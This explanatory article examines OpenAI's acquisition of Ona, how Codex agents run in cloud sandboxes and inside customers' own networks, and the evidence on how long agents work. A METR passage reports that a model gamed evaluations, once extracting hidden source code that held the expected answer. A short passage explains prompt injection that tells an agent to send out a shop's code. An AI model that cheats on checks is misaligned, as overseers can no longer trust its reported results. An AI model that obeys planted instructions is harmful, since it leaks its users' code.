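# Why OpenAI Bought Ona: Persistent, Secure Cloud Environments for Codex Agents

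## What did OpenAI announce, and what are Codex and Ona?

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, a firm whose software runs AI agents on machines in the cloud. OpenAI wanted its own agent, Codex, to run on machines that the user's employer controls and to keep working after the user closes their laptop.

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and picks the next action, repeating this until the task is done. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might run the test, read the error, change a line of code, and run the test again. A chatbot would suggest the change, but the person would have to edit the code and rerun the test.

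The agent does all of this in an environment, which is a computer together with its files, installed tools, settings, network access and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). For an online shop, the environment might hold a copy of the shop's code, the right version of the Python programming language, a test database and its password. Without the database, the agent can still write code, but it can't test whether the code works.

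Many developers run agents on their own machines. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) notes that these agents stop when the workstation shuts down.

### Codex

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. OpenAI added a cloud version in May 2025 and a desktop app in February 2026. The company had previously used the name for a different product, a 2021 language model that turned plain English into code.

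By the spring of 2026, Codex was much more than a coding tool. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), published on 16 April, announced that Codex could operate Mac applications with its own cursor and connect to outside services through more than 90 new plugins. Codex could also now schedule future work for itself and resume long tasks later, "potentially across days or weeks". By 2 June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20 percent of users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They used Codex mainly to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. However, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data by its staff and two academics it paid as contractors, found that the most common tasks in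 every group of users involved producing software.

Work scheduled over weeks is hard to run on a laptop that its owner shuts every evening. OpenAI already had a container-based cloud service for Codex, so some of the work had moved off laptops well before the Ona deal.

A container is a packaged set of programs and files that runs separately from others on the same machine but shares that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and processor time. Two projects that need different versions of Python can run in separate containers on one server without conflict. A virtual machine provides more separation because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the host machine's hardware and software isolate it from its neighbours. People use virtual machines to run Windows inside a Mac, and a server rented from a cloud provider is usually a virtual machine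 too.

### Ona, formerly Gitpod

Ona's business is older than the current generation of agents. Its legal name is Gitpod GmbH, and it traded as Gitpod for more than five years. Ona (2025) traced the product back to a one-click online code editor for GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code, in its post about the name change. Gitpod later began supplying cloud development environments.

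A cloud development environment is a ready-made workspace on a remote machine. A developer opens a project in the browser and finds the code, tools and settings already in place. Without this, setup might take up the first day on a new project. Configuration files list what the workspace must contain, so the platform can rebuild it for another person or after something goes wrong. This suits agents because they also need a working computer at short notice and can't ask a colleague which version of the database to install.

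Gitpod renamed itself Ona in September 2025. InfoQ's *Gitpod Rebrands to Ona* (2025) described the change as a move from the code editor to AI-driven software engineering. It listed three parts of the new platform: environments, agents that work in them, and "guardrails", meaning permissions, audit records and limits on commands. Ona reported that its agents had co-authored 60% of the code changes its own engineers merged in one week, but the figure is self-reported and the period is short.

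Some of Gitpod's old users were unhappy. InfoQ quoted one commenter on the forum Hacker News who mourned Gitpod as a once great product that had become "a generic AI agent". Another commenter saw an agent layer on top of the existing environment product. That description seems more accurate, and it helps explain the purchase, since OpenAI already had an agent and mostly described wanting the environment product underneath.

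That layer could run in Ona's cloud or in the customer's own. A customer's own cloud is a private network of machines that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and administers itself. For example, a bank might keep its payments code on rented Amazon servers, inside a network where its engineers decide who may connect. An agent that runs there is subject to the same rules as everything else in that network. This seems to matter to Ona's customers, which the company said, without naming any, included the oldest bank in the US, one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds.

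### The deal and the reasons for it

Neither company published a price, and Quartz and SiliconANGLE reported the terms as undisclosed. eWeek guessed in *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Make Codex Safer for Enterprise Developers* that the acquisition was small. The sale was subject to regulatory approval, and the two companies were to stay separate until it closed. Both companies wrote that Ona's staff would then join the Codex team.

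OpenAI first argued that the most valuable work Codex does now takes hours or days instead of minutes. It said people who hand over such work should be able to check progress, give direction, make decisions and review results from anywhere, without having to stay with the machine where the work began.

According to the announcement, Ona would supply secure, persistent environments in which agents have the tools, systems and context they need to make progress over time. "Persistent" is a slightly odd word here, because in 2025 Ona promoted its environments as keeping source code and secrets "short-lived". SiliconANGLE also lists as a benefit that Ona deletes its sandboxes once they are no longer needed. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the programs inside it can read, change or contact. The two descriptions are compatible if an environment lasts as long as its task and is then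 deleted.

OpenAI turned next to Ona's experience of moving developers off their local machines, and to the customers the two companies already shared. That experience, it argued, would let agents continue inside a customer's cloud with every laptop closed. Only after this did it come to the needs of organisations that are putting agents into production, meaning into the systems a business actually depends on. For them a capable model is just one part of the matter. OpenAI named five things over which they should have control:

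1. Where agents run. A bank may insist on its own cloud.
2. What agents can access. An agent that is repairing the website has no business in the payroll system.
3. The scope of credentials. A scoped credential works only for named resources and actions, and often only for a limited time: it might allow an agent to read one store of code until the evening and do nothing else.
4. The logging of activity, so that somebody can find out afterwards which commands an agent ran.
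5. The path of work through review. In software this usually means a pull request, a proposed change to the code that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it.

Only one of these, control over where agents run, strictly requires something like Ona's ability to work inside the customer's cloud. A service on OpenAI's own machines could in principle offer limits on access, narrow credentials, logs and review, although customers would have to trust OpenAI to enforce them. The argument therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI called Ona's customer-controlled execution model, in which the agent acts inside the organisation's cloud while OpenAI provides the "intelligence and orchestration", meaning the model and the coordination of the work. Some information must still pass between the two sides, since an agent can't use a model without sending it input.

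The announcement ended with software examples of the sustained work OpenAI had in mind: running tests, resolving issues, modernising old applications and fixing vulnerabilities. Although it also discussed knowledge work, it described engineering teams more concretely than any other customers.

Johannes Landgraf, Ona's co-founder and chief executive, wrote that he had not been considering a sale three months earlier, but that conversations with OpenAI's leadership and the Codex team changed that. In his account, large companies look slow because mistakes can do so much damage, such as breaking a customer's workflow or exposing sensitive data. Agents at these companies therefore need context (a place inside the systems where the work happens), control (clear boundaries around data, credentials and permissions) and collaboration (people and agents passing work between teams and sessions without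 losing its state). Landgraf wrote that Ona had the environments for this, while OpenAI had the frontier models, the product polish and a reach that Ona could never have achieved alone. He also cited agreement with OpenAI's mission, a reason founders often give when they sell their companies, though it may well be true.

### What the usage figures show

Both companies supported their case with growth figures, and every one of these figures is the company's own count.

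Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI, reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March. OpenAI put the number at more than 3 million in mid-April. It reached 4 million in mid-May, according to eWeek, and passed 5 million by the start of June. In the Ona announcement, OpenAI called this a rise of 400% "from earlier this year". That is a fivefold increase, consistent with Johnston and colleagues' finding that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June.

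Other growth rates are harder to reconcile. OpenAI also reported that Codex use had grown more than sixfold since the desktop app came out in February. But it told Fortune that the March figure was already more than triple the number before a new model arrived in early February. That implies an early-February number of roughly half a million at most, and growth of more than ninefold by June. "More than sixfold" is still literally correct, and OpenAI may have measured from a different day or counted differently. The units also differ, since OpenAI reported 3 million *developers* in April and 5 million *people* in June. Codex use grew very fast on any of these readings, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

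Ona's figures are less informative. OpenAI said Ona had helped 2 million developers work in cloud environments. Ona had published the same number in September 2025, on the day it changed its name from Gitpod, so the figure mostly describes the older product and probably counts everyone who ever used it. Landgraf said weekly agent sessions had risen 13-fold since the beginning of 2026. That figure does measure agent use, but he gave no starting point, so sessions could have risen from 100 to 1,300 or from 100,000 to 1.3 million.

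None of these numbers shows how many tasks ran for hours, which is the starting point of OpenAI's argument. The closest statistic seems to be in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which reports that in May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work. That is up sharply from the 2.1% that Johnston and colleagues reported for December 2025. But the eight hours are a model's estimate of how long an experienced person would need, and an agent might finish the same job in twenty minutes or take all night. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of individual accounts, and included only people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

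Johnston and colleagues measured running time directly, by adding up how long each user's agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had 2.5 hours of agent activity. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because several agents were running at once. Totals outside OpenAI were substantially lower, and the median user there used Codex only occasionally during the day. These daily totals don't show how long any one task ran, since 2.5 hours could be a single long run or fifteen runs of ten minutes. The method also excludes any gap of more than 30 minutes. If an agent worked for an hour, waited overnight for someone's approval and then worked for another hour, the task would count as two hours of activity, although its environment had to persist until morning.

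So the published numbers don't prove OpenAI's claim about hours and days, but they are only weak evidence against it. If an agent stops when its owner shuts the laptop, people will learn not to give it overnight jobs, and few such jobs will appear in the data even if many people want to run them.

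## How did Codex run tasks before the deal, and why did long work strain it?

Before the deal, Codex ran both on developers' own computers and in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's June announcement said Ona would expand Codex "beyond work tied to a single device or active session", but the cloud service was already a year old by then, and its tasks didn't depend on anyone's laptop. Long work was difficult in both places. On a laptop, Codex could use most of what the developer could use, but only while the laptop stayed on. Tasks in OpenAI's cloud could keep running overnight, but without many of the systems that a long job needs.

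### On a person's own machine

A Codex session is called a thread. A few days before the deal, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* distinguished local threads from cloud threads. A local thread runs on the user's machine, where Codex edits the user's files and runs the installed tools. If the machine can reach the company's test database over the office network, Codex can in principle reach it too.

Two controls limit this. The first is a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, commands inside it can write only to the project folder and temporary directories and can't use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The second is an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the standard preset, Codex works freely inside the project folder but asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

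Codex loses little time by stopping to ask when the developer is watching, but it can lose hours when nobody is. Suppose a developer at an online shop tells Codex at 6:00 p.m. to upgrade the checkout code, then goes home. At 6:40, Codex needs to download a package, asks for permission, and waits until morning.

OpenAI offered several ways around this. The developer could allow network access in advance and restrict it to listed sites. The optional filter that does this also blocks private network addresses by default, so the test database would need its own exception. The developer could also send approval requests to a second agent, which checks for risks such as data leaks or destroyed files and refuses the riskiest actions, or switch off the prompts and accept whatever the sandbox allowed. None of these settings helps if the computer goes to sleep. The developer can resume the thread the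 next day with the edited files still on disk, but a shutdown ends any test or server that was running.

A machine that stays on solves that problem, and by spring Codex could use one. On 16 April OpenAI added connections to remote "devboxes" over SSH to the desktop app, as an alpha (early test) feature. A devbox is a development machine, usually in a data centre or a company's cloud account, and SSH is the standard encrypted way to run commands on another computer. A devbox can stay on all night inside the company's network, next to the test database. This was the closest thing Codex had to what OpenAI later said it wanted from Ona. But the customer had to supply the machine, install the right tools, decide which credentials to leave on it, and shut it down when nobody needed it. One engineer can do that in an afternoon, but a company with four hundred engineers needs software for it, which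 Gitpod had been selling for years.

### In OpenAI's cloud

The earlier Codex cloud took all of this off the customer's hands. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, as it read in April 2026, describes what happened after a user submitted a task. For the shop's checkout upgrade, the sequence would have been roughly this:

1. The developer pushes the code to GitHub, or hands over the task from a local session, which brings along any unfinished edits.
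2. Codex prepares a container on machines that OpenAI manages and checks out the right branch, meaning the version of the code to work on. The standard container image comes with common programming languages already installed.
3. A setup script installs whatever else the project needs. The internet is available during this phase, and so are any secrets (passwords and keys) that the team has stored for the environment.
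4. Codex removes the secrets and applies the internet setting for the agent, which is off unless the team has allowed limited or full access.
5. The agent runs terminal commands in a loop until it is done. It has no tools beyond the terminal and the command-line programs that the team provides.
6. The agent presents its answer with a diff, a line-by-line list of what it changed. The developer can then open a pull request or ask for more work.

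This suited tasks where the code repository contained everything the agent needed, such as fixing a date format or adding a missing test. It also let a developer start several such jobs at once from a phone. Problems arose when a task depended on something outside the repository, and most of these problems came from four design choices.

**The container ran on OpenAI's machines.** This protected the developer's computer and any unrelated data, since a command that deleted every file would destroy only a disposable container. But the agent was also outside the customer's private network, so it could not reach a test database that accepts connections only from inside the company.

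**The internet was off while the agent worked.** The main danger of internet access is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, hoping it will follow them. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the shop's code to some address. Without a network connection, the agent can't load the page, and it can't send the code even if it reads the same instruction somewhere else. But it also can't fetch a package it discovers it needs, or try a purchase on the payment provider's test site.

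This rarely matters on a ten-minute job, because whoever wrote the setup script could probably guess what the agent would need. Over ten hours, the agent is much more likely to need something nobody thought of. The team could turn on internet access, but OpenAI sent all outbound traffic through a proxy (a server that relays and can filter connections) built for web traffic. Most databases use their own protocols, so internet access alone probably wouldn't have let the agent reach the test database either.

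**The agent never held the secrets, so it couldn't leak them.** The setup script could use a key to download the company's private packages, but the key was removed before the agent ran its first command. This was a problem for any test that had to log in to something while the agent was working.

The workarounds were poor. If the setup script could reach the test database, it could log in and copy some data into the container. But the copy would slowly go out of date, and a shop may not be allowed to copy customer records to another company's machines. The team could instead store the password in an ordinary environment variable, a named setting that programs can read. The variable would last for the full task, but the agent could then read the password, which the rule was meant to prevent.

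**The saved state was a starting point.** Codex cached a container for up to 12 hours so that new tasks and follow-ups could begin quickly. The 12-hour limit applied to the age of the cached copy, not the length of a task. The copy held the container as the setup script had left it, with the default branch of the code. When a task started from the cache, Codex checked out the task's branch and ran an optional maintenance script to update the installed packages. For Business and Enterprise customers, everyone with access to an environment shared the same cache, which would hardly suit one agent's unfinished work but makes sense for a common starting point.

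The benefit was a clean, predictable start for every task. But if the agent spent three hours filling a test database inside its container, the cached copy did not include that database. The agent's code changes were saved as a diff, but there was no similar way to save the other things it had built.

OpenAI had already done more about the agent's other kind of memory, its context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. According to OpenAI's manual, when a long task overflows the window, Codex compacts the thread by summarising what matters and discarding the rest, as many times as necessary. Compaction loses detail, so on a long job it helps if the agent can go back to its own files, logs and test results, which makes losing those files more harmful.

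OpenAI acknowledged the service's limits and advised customers who couldn't make their development setup work in the cloud to run Codex locally, on a devbox, or in CI (continuous integration, the machines that automatically test each proposed code change). The companies most likely to need this advice have large, old and tangled systems, and they are also the ones with jobs that take days. Ona put the agent's environment inside the customer's network. OpenAI began replacing its earlier cloud service around the start of October 2026.

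### How long are the tasks that agents can do?

All this matters only because agents can do long tasks, which they clearly can. But most of the published evidence, such as OpenAI's eight-hour figure for user requests, measures how long the work would take a person rather than how long the agent's environment has to last.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and makes six attempts at each. It has also paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and timed them. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. For example,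 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR says the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write the code in one go.

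Horizons grew very quickly in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

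METR then built a harder set of tasks and published results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

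The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. A horizon estimated at one working week could then be anywhere from about two days to more than two weeks.

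METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and software can usually check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the results useful. In the same month as the Ona announcement, METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how cheating was counted, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A company that leaves an agent alone overnight would want to know how the agent got its result, as well as whether the tests passed.

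OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers' work are closer to how people really use Codex. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates that OpenAI published in November for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

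That is fast improvement for seven months, but still far short of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that real work is much messier than METR's tasks and that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam asks for 80 percent reliability instead of 50. Faisal reports that, by that standard, agents at OpenAI could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and agents at Google about nine. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

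Naam is right that METR's horizon is a poor guide to what an agent will reliably finish in an office. But the 80 percent figure doesn't show that people should delegate only quarter-hour jobs. Delegating half-day tasks can still be worthwhile if the agent completes a third of them and checking each result takes ten minutes. Some of the gap may also come from the environment. METR gives agents what they need for each task, while a real job may depend on a system the agent can't reach or a fact only a colleague knows. The success rates don't separate those causes from lack of ability.

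### How long do agents actually run?

There is less direct evidence about running time. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had seen GPT-5-Codex, its coding model at the time, work alone for more than seven hours on large tasks. That figure is now dated, and it described some of the model's longest runs in testing, so it doesn't show how long tasks usually ran.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives a newer figure. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent activity. Much of it ran in parallel. Even among ordinary Codex users, Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 percent had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. So this total, like the daily ones for OpenAI's staff, doesn't show how long any single task ran.

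Epoch AI, a research group, has evidence that an agent can quickly finish work that would take a person a long time. It examined the code changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed to write each change unaided. In a small but growing share of cases, the changes one contributor merged in a day would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates, though some of the work may have begun on earlier days.

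So the measurements of human time don't by themselves support OpenAI's claim that valuable work now takes hours or days. If agents keep getting faster, the same task could need its environment for less time. Tasks that involve waiting support the claim better. In OpenAI's November figures, agents had one of their highest success rates, 79 percent, at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, compared with 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run takes little effort but lasts as long as the run, and a faster agent can't shorten it. The same is true of slow test suites, large data migrations and staged software releases.

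Agents also wait for people. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Suppose the agent upgrading the shop's checkout code stops at six in the evening with a question, and the developer answers at nine the next morning. In the earlier Codex cloud, the cached container would have expired by then, and the agent would have had to start again from the setup script.

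## How does Ona run an agent inside a customer's own cloud?

Ona splits its software into two parts. One part runs inside the customer's cloud account, where it creates machines, copies code onto them and runs agents. Ona hosts the other part, which signs people in and assigns work. Because the agents run inside the customer's account, they can reach internal systems that the earlier Codex cloud usually couldn't. But the model runs outside the customer's network, so an agent has to send text out to it to get each next step.

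### The management plane and the runners

Ona has a management plane, which coordinates the work, and runners, which carry it out. According to Ona's *Architecture Overview*, the management plane handles sign-in, organisation settings, runner coordination, the dashboard, and the API that other programs use to control Ona. A runner creates environments, fetches source code, delivers secrets, and runs agents, builds and tests. A company can have several runners under the same management plane, for example one in Frankfurt and one in Virginia.

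Only the runner handles source code. It copies repositories using credentials stored on the runner, according to Ona's *Runner infrastructure*, so Ona's central service, the management plane, doesn't need a customer's GitHub credentials. In May 2026 Ona called the separation between the runner and the management plane "a security boundary" and promised that source code, credentials and build artifacts (such as compiled programs) never reach the management plane.

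If this works as described, an attacker who breaks into the management plane won't find every customer's code there. The attacker could still do damage, because the management plane controls what runners start and stores the rules they enforce. For example, an administrator can use the dashboard to ban a dangerous command, which the runner then blocks agents from using, but the attacker might be able to lift that ban.

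The management plane also seems to hold some information about the work, because Ona says people can search the dashboard for sessions by repository, branch, project and task details. A company should probably assume that Ona can see a task name like "fix the login flaw in mobile payments", even if it can't see the code.

The runner contacts the management plane over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, so the customer's firewall has to allow those outbound connections. On AWS, the customer can use PrivateLink instead of the public internet, which keeps the traffic on Amazon's network. According to Ona's *Networking*, that link ends in AWS's Northern Virginia region. A bank with a runner in Frankfurt would therefore keep its code in Germany but send its coordination messages to the United States.

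Some of those messages are routine health reports. Every five minutes, the runner checks that it can reach the AWS services it needs and reports the result to the management plane. Customers can also turn on a feature that sends performance metrics to Ona. Since September these have included counts of model requests by outcome, but no prompts, responses or credentials, according to Ona's release notes (2026). The runner stores a copy of everything it sends this way so the customer can audit it.

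### The designs on AWS and Google Cloud

On AWS, an Ona template creates the whole runner inside the customer's private network. Ona estimates that setup takes 30 to 60 minutes, though a bank's security review would almost certainly take longer.

The central component, the orchestrator, starts and stops environments. It runs in a container on Fargate, an Amazon service that runs containers without the customer having to manage a server. A separate proxy routes traffic to the environments, and another container can export metrics. Each environment is its own EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from Amazon. In April 2026 Ona added a database, with a backup in Amazon's file storage, so the record of conversations with Ona's own agent also stays in the customer's account.

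Engineers connect to their environments through the customer's load balancer, a server that passes incoming connections to the right machine. The load balancer uses a web address that the customer owns, and the traffic bypasses Ona's central gateways.

A company that forbids traffic to the public internet can give the runner private connections to the AWS services it depends on. Ona lists 16 of these connections. Each costs about $7.20 a month per availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region), for a total of roughly $115 a month per zone before data charges, which is trivial for a bank. The agent would still need an approved source of software packages, such as copies the bank keeps internally.

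The Google Cloud version follows the same pattern. The orchestrator and the environments run on Compute Engine, Google's equivalent of EC2. A Redis database holds the runner's state, and Google's file storage holds a cache of earlier builds. Customers set up this version with Terraform, a tool for creating cloud resources from configuration files.

Google Cloud customers also choose how people reach the environments. By default, the load balancer accepts connections from the internet, so anyone can try to contact an environment even though it runs inside the customer's own cloud. Customers can instead limit connections to their company's own network, but according to Ona, this requires a VPN or a dedicated line to Google, plus two extra network segments.

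Customers who don't want to manage any of this can use Ona Cloud, where Ona supplies the machines:

| | Ona Cloud | Customer's AWS or Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | Immediate | 30–60 minutes |
| Who manages the machines | Ona | The customer |
| Where code runs | Ona's machines in Frankfurt or Northern Virginia | The customer's private network |
| Network control | Standard | Full, including VPNs and private links |
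| Plan | Core | Enterprise |

Ona Cloud keeps the machines that run code separate from the management plane, but both belong to Ona. A bank that can't put its code on a supplier's machines would have the same basic problem with Ona Cloud as with the earlier Codex cloud. Ona's *AWS runners* recommends the self-hosted version for companies that need code and execution to stay in their AWS network.

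### How Codex ran inside Ona

Before the deal, Ona advertised itself as an alternative to Codex. In *The enterprise version of Codex just dropped (but it's not from OpenAI)* (2025), Ona argued that most engineering teams couldn't use Codex at work because it ran in OpenAI's cloud and on OpenAI's models. Ona's runner sat in the customer's network, and the customer picked the model, usually from Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from several companies, or from the customer's own endpoint.

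By the summer of 2026 Ona customers could use Codex too. Codex consists of a model and a separate program called a harness, which sends text to the model and carries out the commands it returns. OpenAI publishes the harness as open source, so Ona could install it in an environment and connect it to a model separately. Ona calls the combination Codex Agent. A user starts an environment, picks Codex from the conversation menu and describes the task. Codex can then read the repository, run commands and open pull requests, as far as the organisation's policies allow.

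On Ona Cloud, Codex could use the organisation's existing model access or a user's personal ChatGPT account. According to Ona, model requests made through a personal account counted against the user's ChatGPT plan, and Ona charged only for the machine.

In early July 2026, almost a month after the announcement, Ona's *Model access* listed Codex Agent as supported on Ona Cloud only. A bank could run Ona's own agent in its AWS account or Codex on Ona's machines. Ona didn't yet officially support Codex in the bank's own account, which was the combination OpenAI had said it was buying Ona to provide.

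Ona closed that gap quickly. On 25 June it had already fixed how AWS runners handled OpenAI's models on one of the Bedrock routes. On 27 July, Google Cloud release notes from Ona (2026) announced a preview that installed the Codex command-line tool in environments for selected Enterprise customers. By 5 August the AWS release notes included several fixes to Codex conversations. The deal closed on 10 August, so Ona did at least some of this while still a separate company. By the autumn, Ona offered Codex Agent with GPT-6 models to Enterprise customers on both clouds.

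The technical obstacles to running Codex in a customer's cloud seem to have been modest, because the agent and the system for running it there both already existed, and one of them was free to copy.

### A two-day Java upgrade

Imagine that a German bank wants to move one payments service from Java 17 to Java 25. The bank has an Ona runner in AWS's Frankfurt region, stores its code on GitHub's public service, and has set up OpenAI's API as its model provider. With the autumn version of Codex Agent, the job might go like this:

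1. On Monday morning an engineer opens the Ona dashboard on a laptop and starts an environment for the payments project. The management plane checks who the engineer is and what they may do. It receives the engineer's identity and the project's name.
2. The management plane sends an instruction to the runner in the bank's AWS account, along with any policies that apply. Status reports travel back the other way.
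3. The runner starts an EC2 machine in Frankfurt from a disk image that Ona supplies. It copies the payments code from GitHub and delivers the password for the test database. The code goes directly from GitHub to the bank's network, without passing through the management plane. The machine also downloads Java 25 and the libraries that the service needs.
4. The engineer asks Codex for the upgrade and turns on goal mode, in which Codex keeps working until it achieves the goal. On the EC2 machine, the harness combines the request with the project's written instructions for agents. It sends this text to OpenAI through the connection that the bank configured on the runner.
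5. OpenAI's model replies with a command to search for code that newer versions of Java no longer support. The EC2 machine runs the search, and the harness sends back the matching lines. OpenAI has now received some of the bank's source code. This exchange repeats hundreds of times as Codex edits files and compiles them.
6. The EC2 machine runs a test that queries the test database. The query stays inside the bank's network. But the test fails and prints the record that broke it, and somebody had filled the database with real customer data. The harness sends the error message to OpenAI, including a customer's name and account number.
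7. On Monday evening Codex starts the full set of tests, which takes nine hours, and the engineer shuts the laptop. The EC2 machine works all night. The model has nothing to read until the tests finish, so no code leaves the network during that time. The harness sends occasional signals to show that the environment is still in use.
8. On Tuesday Codex reads the results and fixes the remaining failures. The engineer adds a message asking it to leave the logging library alone, and Codex takes this up as it works. The EC2 machine then sends the finished changes to GitHub and opens a pull request for a colleague to review.

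Ona kept its central promise in this example, because the management plane never handled the source code. The service's complete code stayed on GitHub and the EC2 machine. But OpenAI received the parts that Codex read, and a customer's details that the bank almost certainly didn't intend to send.

A bank can reduce that last risk by putting invented records in the test database, but it still has to send code, because a model can't fix a file without the relevant part of it. If the service has 2,000 files and Codex opens 150, the model provider may see most of those 150.

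### Where the model provider changes the route

Everything the harness sends in steps 4 to 8 goes to the provider the bank has chosen. With OpenAI's API, it goes to OpenAI's servers under the bank's own API key.

The bank can also put a gateway in between, which is a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format and passes them on. A bank might use one to keep its own log or to remove account numbers before passing the text on. Ona can attach the engineer's email address or employee number to each request to identify who started the work. If the gateway forwards requests to OpenAI, OpenAI still receives whatever the gateway didn't remove.

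With Amazon Bedrock, the text goes to Amazon. OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock has its own version of the interface Codex uses, so requests don't go through OpenAI's hosted API. That could be an advantage for the bank in the example. Its payments service already runs on AWS, so it wouldn't have to show its code to any company other than Amazon and GitHub.

Bedrock doesn't necessarily keep the text in Germany, though. The bank can send its requests to a European address if Amazon offers the model there, but Ona's default setting lets Amazon process each request in any supported commercial region worldwide. The only other setting restricts processing to the United States. Ona also supports another Amazon service, Bedrock Mantle, which has a separate address for each region. Ona's guide to it doesn't specify where the model runs, so the bank would have to ask Amazon.

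Ona's Bedrock connections work only with AWS runners, so companies on Google Cloud must use OpenAI directly or a compatible gateway.

Ona on AWS also lets a company run Codex in managed cloud environments with models from Bedrock. OpenAI had supported Bedrock only for Codex sessions on a person's own machine, not for its cloud agents. A company that wanted to avoid OpenAI's API therefore had to run Codex on laptops or maintain its own development machines. Some features are missing from the Ona and Bedrock setup, including OpenAI's faster processing option.

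### Is the execution model really "customer-controlled"?

In its job advertisement *Product Engineer, Ona*, OpenAI still describes the team's work as helping agents operate in "secure, customer-controlled cloud environments".

The description is fair for the machines, because the bank chooses their location and size, decides what they can connect to, and can delete them. If Codex does something alarming, the bank's security team can cut off the machine's network access without asking OpenAI. In the earlier Codex cloud, customers couldn't put their own firewall around the container.

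Ona overstates its data protection when it writes that, with a runner in the customer's network, "sensitive assets never leave your infrastructure." That can't be literally true of source code when the agent uses a model hosted elsewhere, and Ona lists only OpenAI and Bedrock as routes to the GPT-6 models. The narrower claim, that code doesn't reach the management plane, is much easier to defend.

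The customer also has limited control over the software on its machines. Ona supplies the disk image for the environments and the programs that make up the runner, and it regularly issues updates. Customers can choose a time window for runner updates, but Ona's code still runs alongside their own. Renting the machine itself doesn't eliminate the bank's risk from a faulty or malicious update, which would start inside its network. The bank's firewall could limit where that update sent data, and banks accept similar risks from many other suppliers.

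OpenAI said it would provide the "orchestration". In Ona's design, it could do this through the management plane while the harness runs on the customer's machine. OpenAI's Agents API, which OpenAI (2026) put into public beta on 10 September, divides the work differently. OpenAI handles the session, including recovering from failures and summarising long conversations, and the customer can supply the sandbox where commands run. Both arrangements run commands in the customer's cloud, but the second seems to leave much more of the session with OpenAI. A bank evaluating a "customer-controlled" product should ask where the harness runs and where the conversation history is stored.

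Before OpenAI acquired Ona on 10 August, the bank could have used Ona to coordinate the work and OpenAI only for the model. Now, if it uses OpenAI's API, it depends on one company for the management plane, the runner software and the model. If it uses Bedrock instead, its model requests go to Amazon, but OpenAI still owns the management plane and the runner software.

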